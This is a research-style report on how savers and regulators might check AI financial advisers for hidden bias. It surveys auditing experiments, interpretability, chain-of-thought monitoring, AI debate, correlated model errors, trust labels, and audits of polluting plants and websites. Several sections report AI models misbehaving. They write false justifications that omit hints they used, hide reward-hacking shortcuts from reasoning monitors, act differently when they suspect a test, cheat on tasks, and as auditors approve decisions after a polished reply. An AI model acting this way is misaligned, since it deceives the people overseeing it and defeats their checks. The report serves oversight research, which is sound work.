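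The success rates still don't carry over to a commercial adviser. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find than a fault that developed gradually in ordinary training. Their main results come from one model, now old, and the investigator was weak by current standards. A stronger investigator would probably make better use of the tools, though a stronger adviser might be harder to audit.

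The test was lenient to the auditor too, since an audit could count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A regulator that received ten accusations, only one of them correct, would have to do a lot of checking before it could act. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the investigator would accuse a model that had none. A saver would also need to know that to judge how much a clean report should reassure her.

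The order of difficulty does carry over to larger, more complicated systems. There is no obvious reason why a bias that appears only on certain topics or with certain users would be easier to find in them.

### How much interpretability researchers can explain

Five of the investigator's tools came from interpretability research. One, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into patterns that each seem to concern one topic. Another, an activation oracle, is a model trained to describe that activity in words.

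With these tools, investigators sometimes found what they missed through conversation alone. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. For one version, investigators discovered this in 1 of 16 audits using conversation alone, 8 using the sparse autoencoder and 14 using the activation oracle. But they discovered it in 15 with each of two helpers that never looked inside the model. On the easiest group of models, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training against confession, investigators did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than without them. Access to an adviser's internals therefore helps an auditor only if it can use what it sees to ask the right question.

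Interpretability researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much they could explain. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September, reports that different teams had mapped the same model and got different results. When researchers used such maps for practical work like lie detection, simpler methods generally did at least as well. Google DeepMind's team had already given up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

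In October Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published a much more hopeful essay. Researchers had come to believe that each neuron, one of the simple units that make up a neural network, mixes unrelated concepts. Their standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked again and decided that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives his estimates for Qwen3-32B, a large open model. He counts a neuron's two directions of response separately, as "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

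Cammarata's 2023 project explained 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. If the sample is typical, about 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons still lack one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay, welcomes the work but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary.

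Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account, because a neuron that detects pointed objects may do something quite different in combination with others. The second objection matters more for an audit. An auditor might label one neuron "low charges", another "well-known company" and a third "retirement". None of these labels is suspicious, but the model's lean towards one provider could still come from how it combines the neurons.

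Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of how models work, and that the team now gives more attention to research that could improve safety within 18 months. Part of this research is investigating misbehaviour that has already come to light. A regulator that had found the retirement lean by counting could use the same kind of help to investigate what inside the adviser triggers the recommendation. This is more modest than certifying that a model contains no hidden bias, and for now it is more realistic.

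### Reading an adviser's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read this text without any knowledge of neurons, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes it as potentially far more useful for spotting misbehaviour than actions and answers alone. If the adviser wrote "this provider pays us" before recommending a fund, the auditor would have most of the evidence needed to show hidden influence.

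But a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers added hints to exam questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

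A written explanation can still be useful if it doesn't mention a hint. Exame also reports work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can affect the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the first test counted as faithful by other measures.

Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), discusses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose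 from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

An auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen far less talk of shortcuts and might have approved of the result. This was a single small run, so the exact figures may not recur, but the comparison supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. Similarly, if an adviser's maker penalised any reasoning that mentioned a provider's commission, the mentions might disappear while the adviser still brought up the fund in 30% of conversations.

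*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Auditors should therefore ask how a company trained its model before they rely on the model's written reasoning, and compare that reasoning with what the model does.

Even without such a penalty, the reasoning may become less informative. In one study, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly poor at controlling their written reasoning when instructed to, which helps auditors. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some kinds of training increase this control, and that better base models can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures are imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through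 their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and he considers this a reason to quickly develop tools that examine a model's internals.

### AI auditors that accept an explanation

AI systems do more and more of this reading because people can't keep up with the volume. Exame describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security setting. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

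OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the checker did worse. The checker may have accepted a plausible excuse in the reasoning. The institute also points out that both models could miss the same fault for the same reason, since they came from the same family. It had little choice of models, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped a checker catch problems it would have missed, so the result is a reason for caution about this arrangement rather than about reading the reasoning in general.

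Rohit Krishnan's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026) tested more directly whether an AI auditor gives way to the party it audits. Krishnan set up 150 borderline cases about purchasing, access to systems and the disclosure of AI models' weaknesses. In each, the audited AI had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the rules. The auditor first gave a verdict in private. In most cases the audited AI could then reply, after which the auditor gave a final verdict.

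The auditors usually noticed the missing evidence at once. But in 12% of cases they were suspicious at first and later approved the decision without receiving any new evidence, sometimes with caveats. This fell to 4% when Krishnan reminded them to stay independent and not to treat a confident or polished explanation as evidence. In the 25 cases where the audited AI couldn't reply, the auditors didn't wrongly approve any decisions.

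These numbers are small. An auditor that wrongly approved 12% of cases whatever it heard would still have a 4% chance of approving none out of 25. Krishnan also built the cases to be borderline, so the rates would probably be lower in an ordinary mix. The result is still believable, because it could happen without a bribe or bad intentions. An auditor has to listen to the company it audits, which may have a good answer, and Krishnan accepts that a system with no right of reply would be worse in other ways. He suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only if it receives evidence that answers the objection or explains why the objection no longer matters. It would help the saver if auditors published their first verdict along with the final one, so that others could see what had changed and why.

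### Tests for sycophancy and manipulation in deployed advisers

Researchers can already measure some well-understood faults, which makes those faults easier to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems look for training methods that would reduce ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a test that the systems hadn't trained against, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for faults that researchers have already identified and have a benchmark for, but they won't have a benchmark for an adviser's preference for one fund provider until somebody suspects it.

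Companies test for these faults before they release a model, but they choose what to measure and what to compare it with. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has about fifteen pages on harmful manipulation and includes testing by outsiders. It classes manipulation as misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, which is a different problem from an ordinary adviser nudging its own users. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the report, criticizes Google for comparing the new model sometimes with one predecessor and sometimes with another, so that the new one always comes out ahead. The clearest case in the review is sycophancy.

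A model may also behave differently in a test. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity during the pre-release audit to counteract its awareness of being tested. Exame reports a November 2026 study in which OpenAI looked for written signs that six models suspected a test. Depending on the model, these signs appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real use that OpenAI analysed. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, but it makes a good score harder to interpret. This is less of a problem for questions about index funds, because an auditor's question can look exactly like a saver's.

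Outside testers compare deployed models, though not always on influence. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while models from several other companies had rates above 10%. A low rate is a good sign that a model is honest in its tasks, but it doesn't show a saver whether the adviser prefers one provider, since an adviser could complete every task properly and still have that preference.

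The more direct evidence about advice comes from studies on narrow questions. For example, Zhi and colleagues counted investment recommendations and found a preference for Microsoft in seven models. An auditor could repeat such a count on a current adviser within days. An open-ended audit could find a bias that nobody had thought to ask about, but researchers have measured how often this happens only in models like PRISM-4, where they planted the bias themselves.

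## Experiments on people given a rival AI, a second opinion or a trust label

A saver who shows her adviser's answer to a rival AI may change her mind, and one who sees a certificate for the adviser may decide to follow its advice. Neither reaction shows that she is judging better. The rival may only make her harder to convince, so that she rejects good advice as readily as bad, and the certificate may make her trust every adviser more without helping her judge this one. Experimenters can check whether her judgment has improved by using questions with known answers and counting how often people switch from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often from right to wrong.

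### Two AI debaters or one AI consultant

Most trials compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it, which is wrong half the time. In a debate, one of the two AI systems always defends the right answer. In both formats, a human judge then chooses an answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% after hearing a consultant and 88% after a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the stories had scored about 89% on similar questions. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, a dishonest debater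 could have made up a different story.

These judges lacked only access to a hidden text. The saver is in the same position if she hasn't seen a fund's list of charges, because a rival AI can quote the list and she can check the quotation. But if she has read the list and doesn't know whether 0.1% a year matters, she lacks expertise, and this trial doesn't show that debate can make up for a lack of expertise.

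Debate also needs competent debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the story was also hidden from the judges, they reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% with a human consultant. With the AI systems of the time, debate did no better than consultancy (78% and 80%). The AI debaters quoted less than half as much evidence as the human ones and often repeated themselves. Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later, but when their judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was still usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly.

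They also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, this time with an AI model as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. If people react the same way, a more persuasive adviser is more dangerous when the saver hears it alone, but less dangerous when an equally persuasive opponent answers it.

### Contested claims and unfamiliar subjects

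People often have opinions before they ask for advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people in the US, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge factual claims, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. A debate between two AIs raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

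The overall change with a consultant was small, but many judges switched answers, some to the right one and some away from it. When the consultant argued for the truth and the judge had started out wrong, the judge switched to the right answer in 74.7% of sessions. When it argued for a falsehood and the judge had started out right, the judge gave up the right answer in 50.7%. The judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but a single confident AI still often persuaded them to abandon a right answer.

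Debate mainly helped people keep right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Judges were overconfident after both, though less so after a debate. The AI systems had scientific sources to cite, so the judges lacked information as well as expertise.

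*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to testing expertise alone. Its 507 participants judged statements about little-known developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic passenger flight. The debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see, and they were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than those in the earlier trials. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident.

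| Trial | What the judges lacked | Accuracy with a consultant | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | The story | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | The story | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% (60% unaided) | 88% (60% unaided) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources and expertise on a disputed subject | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
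| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Expertise on an unfamiliar subject | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

The gain of 16 points in the last row probably overstates the effect of debate. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so people who start at 41.3% and guess again will tend to rise towards 50%. After hearing the AI systems, the two groups were about nine points apart, but the trial had only roughly 100 people in each of its five arrangements, and groups of that size can differ by nine points by chance. Together with the COVID-19 trial, this trial still suggests that debate helps people who lack expertise, but much less than it helps people who only lack access to a text.

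When the researchers combined the answers of several judges who had each read the debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Groups that discussed the debate afterwards gained nothing from doing so. Answers given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all answers. A consumer group could have several members read a debate about a fund separately, then compare their votes before discussing it.

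The evidence for letting a third AI judge the debate on a saver's behalf is mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges instructed to act as particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the people themselves.

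Judges may not need the debaters to answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an AI judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 72% with a separate consultant for each answer. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as longer ones. Much of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from seeing the best evidence for both sides. A saver could get some of that benefit by asking one AI to argue for the recommended fund and another to argue for the cheapest alternative.

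### When both systems make the same mistake

In all these trials, the researchers made sure that somebody argued for the right answer. A saver who consults a second chatbot can't count on that, because both chatbots may give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

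Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. So a saver who picks the two best chatbots may get two good advisers with much the same weaknesses.

Later studies of narrower subjects had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. Their errors had an average correlation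 of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Shared errors make a cross-check less reliable, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose an adviser and a rival AI each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent, they agree on 810 right answers and about three wrong ones, so 0.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose the rival is also wrong on half of the adviser's 100 mistakes, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the rate in Kim and colleagues' data. They then agree on 850 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 3.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong, about eight times the rate with independent errors.

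Disagreement loses less of its value than agreement does. In the second case, the two systems disagree on 120 questions, and the adviser is wrong on 70 of them. A saver therefore has good reason to look further when a rival AI disagrees with her adviser, even though their agreement is weaker evidence than she might think.

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts their wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges Goel's team tested gave higher scores to models that resembled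 them, even after accounting for accuracy.

This is a reason to choose a rival AI from another company, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that doing so will remove only part of the problem. The tests also cover only questions with a right answer, so an auditor would have to separately measure shared preferences, such as favouring one of five similar funds.

### How people weigh several opinions

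Even if the AI systems' errors were independent, people would still have to combine their opinions sensibly. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI systems on three kinds of prediction. One was whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Each system was right 70% of the time. With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from about 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and by a similar amount on predicting whether speed-daters wanted to meet again. Predictions of whether defendants would reoffend did not reliably improve. Five advisers brought no further benefit on any task.

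Unanimous AI advice strongly influenced people, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, Tsuchiya and Baba looked at people whose first answer was right when most of the three AI systems were wrong. These people kept their answer 60% of the time when only two systems were wrong, but 21% of the time when all three were. The systems were simple statistical models, chosen for their varied predictions, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Chatbots with highly correlated errors would be unanimously wrong more often, and that is when these people were least likely to keep a right answer.

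A second opinion can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative after showing them an AI's recommendation. In two experiments, some participants always saw a second opinion as well. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but rejected more of its right ones, and overall they were no more accurate. The results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

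The second opinion often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues let people ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Most people also find film reviews easier to judge than pensions, so a saver may not know which of her adviser's answers need a second opinion.

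### How a biased adviser reacts to a second opinion

These experiments hold the first adviser's behaviour fixed. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, studied how human advisers behave when they know the person they advise will also consult someone else.

In their first experiment, advisers saw a grid of 900 dots, of which 301 were filled in. The person they advised saw only nine of the dots, and earned a $5 voucher for estimating the number of filled dots to within ten. The main adviser knew the right number but had a conflict of interest, earning $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. A second adviser could study the whole grid but wasn't told the number, and earned money only if the estimate was accurate.

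Among the main advisers, 78.7% of those who knew about a second adviser exaggerated by ten dots or more, compared with 50.5% of those who didn't know. The average exaggeration was 173 dots among those who knew and 105 among those who didn't. Advisers who knew about the second opinion were also more willing to say that they had tried to maximise their own payoff and cared less about helping. Sah and Loewenstein think a second adviser gives the first one an excuse, since the other person no longer depends on a single source for honest advice. In another experiment, the mere possibility that someone would pay $2 for a second opinion made the first adviser more biased.

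People with two advisers still did better, earning the voucher 48.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for people with only the biased one. Their success rate was about the same whether or not the main adviser knew about the second, so in this setup the honest second opinion made up for the main adviser's extra exaggeration, though a poor one might not have.

In the same experiment, adding an honest adviser lowered people's trust in the biased advice, but that advice kept most of its effect. On a five-point scale, people with only the biased adviser rated their trust in its advice at 2.71, while those who also had an honest one rated it at 2.07. For every 100 dots the biased adviser added, estimates rose by about 28 with one adviser and about 22 with two. Measuring only trust would have overstated how much the second opinion protected people.

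In later experiments, main advisers exaggerated less when they knew that the second adviser was well informed and easy to consult. The risk of losing future business also restrained them. A rival AI is easy to consult, but it is poorly informed about a bias that shows up only across a thousand conversations, so a company that profits from such a bias has little to fear from the rival. An AI adviser doesn't need an excuse to give biased advice, but the people who decide how it earns money might excuse the bias by saying that users can always check with another chatbot. This is a guess about companies based on an experiment with individuals. If it is right, the remedy is a second opinion that can expose the bias, such as a published count by an auditor.

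Telling people about a conflict of interest doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments in which disclosure could reduce trust in the advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. People might feel less obliged to a chatbot than to a broker they meet in person.

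### Labels that say who wrote the advice

Many proposed laws would require companies to label text written by AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether such a label changes a message's influence. They showed 1,601 Americans messages that GPT-4o had written in support of policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

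The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how much their support rose. The increase was almost the same with the AI label as with no label, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The exception was older readers, whose support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people held firm views and tested them in 2024, so readers may react differently to other subjects or now that AI is more familiar.

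Earlier results varied more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. In another, people thought less of a source labelled as AI but were just as willing to use its advice.

These labels are unlikely to improve anyone's judgement much, because they don't distinguish good advice from bad. The saver already knows that her adviser is an AI, but she needs to know whether it favours a provider.

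### Certificates and citations

The evidence on whether certificates raise trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which considers mathematical proofs about software as a signal to investors, reviews earlier work on labels. One 2024 study found that certification labels for AI had no effect, while research on online shops found that seals increased trust and eased customers' worries. Another study proposed a tipping point, below which a label increases trust in a system and above which it adds nothing. If that is right, a company with a poor adviser would gain more from a certificate than a company with a good adviser.

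Researchers also interviewed people about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025). One interviewee distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance. Another worried that technical measures on a label would overwhelm or bore users. Remarks sceptical of AI in general outnumbered those sceptical of regulation by 20 to 8. These interviews don't show whether the wider public would prefer a regulator, an auditor or a company to check AI.

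Citations are the closest thing to a certificate on a single answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes doctors who answered medical questions alone and then with an AI's help. When the doctor had been wrong and the AI was right, the doctor adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if none of its sources seemed to support it, and 77% of the time if at least one did. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the share who kept their own answer was 92% without an apparently supportive source and 35% with one. The doctors trusted answers with citations more, but that trust had little to do with quality. The researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so the answers that had them may also have been more convincing in other ways.

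Citations worked better in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people and difficult factual questions. Showing sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. One possible reason is that people can spot a wrong answer when its source plainly fails to support it, whereas the doctors' figures are for sources they had already judged supportive. A link to an audit report could likewise help a saver who opens it and finds that the auditor never tested for favouritism between funds, but a saver who only sees the link may trust the adviser more for no good reason.

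Even a fairly accurate certificate can lead more people to follow biased advice. Suppose that 1,000 savers each use a different adviser, and that the auditor from the earlier calculation certifies 855 of the 900 sound advisers and 50 of the 100 biased ones. Without certificates, 40% of savers follow the advice they get, including 40 whose adviser is biased. If a certificate raises this share to 60%, and savers with uncertified advisers carry on as before, then 30 savers follow biased advisers that are certified and 20 follow biased advisers that aren't, a total of 50. If only 10% of savers followed uncertified advice, the total would fall to 35. The certificate protects people only if they notice when it is missing, and a company whose adviser failed the audit has no reason to point that out.

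## Field studies of auditors and trust seals in other industries

A certificate protects people only if the auditor reports what it finds, including what its client would rather hide. Few audits of AI advisers exist yet, but factories, websites and bond issuers have paid outsiders to check them for decades, and researchers have tested the accuracy of some of the resulting reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

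The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

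Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use against anyone and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them.

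Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same places and with the same methods. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
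4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare the pollution auditors reported with the true levels in both groups.

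| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, about a third of the readings they passed under the old system were over the limit, compared with about one in twelve under the new one.

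Auditors under the old system seem to have chosen false readings that would attract little attention. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. Back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. The new system reduced this misreporting but didn't end it, since auditors still put 39% of plants in that range when only 14% belonged there.

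Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The result therefore can't be due to better firms joining the new system.

In response, the plants' average pollution fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Plants slightly over the limit were unlikely to be punished heavily, even if an auditor reported them honestly. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

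### Which changes made the auditors honest

The researchers tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one alone. The experiment can't show, for example, whether random assignment would have worked without the back-checks.

The study offers weaker evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell throughout the first year, then jumped when the bonuses began at the start of the second. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise when they began, so something else might have caused the jump. There are also tentative signs that auditors of plants under the old system became more accurate after a back-check on one of their clients.

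Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can just keep the extra money, and one who faces checks but still needs plants to hire it can profit from a reputation for leniency. They estimate the reform's cost at around $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors have any say in who audits whom. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could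 weaken if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors.

### Why untrustworthy websites bought trust seals

Gujarat's plants had to be audited. Where certification is voluntary, the companies that least deserve a certificate may want one most, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. If a certifier checks very little, a dishonest company can get a certificate as easily as an honest one, and the dishonest one may gain more because customers would otherwise have good reason to avoid it.

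TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of websites in the 2000s, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's programs typed a new email address into each form they found and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed the software sites offered and scanned it for spyware.

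Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The gap persisted when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

In these data an untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. By the rule used earlier for clean reports, the seal should have made a visitor more suspicious. Sites kept buying it, and Edelman suggests that many users either trusted seals naively or were slow to learn. The first members were reputable, so later ones could benefit from their reputation. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. But Edelman had to judge the early members by their later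 behaviour, because nobody had tested them at the time.

TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since it earned a fee only when it certified a site. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

### TRUSTe's reply and a stricter rival

TRUSTe (2006) answered an earlier version of the study by calling its process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also pointed to sanctions after complaints, including its termination of Gratis Internet. Of four members that Edelman had singled out, two had left the programme, and TRUSTe said it had listed a third by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two that had left, Maxmoolah, had kept its seal for at least 13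 months. A tester who gave that site an email address received 485 messages a week.

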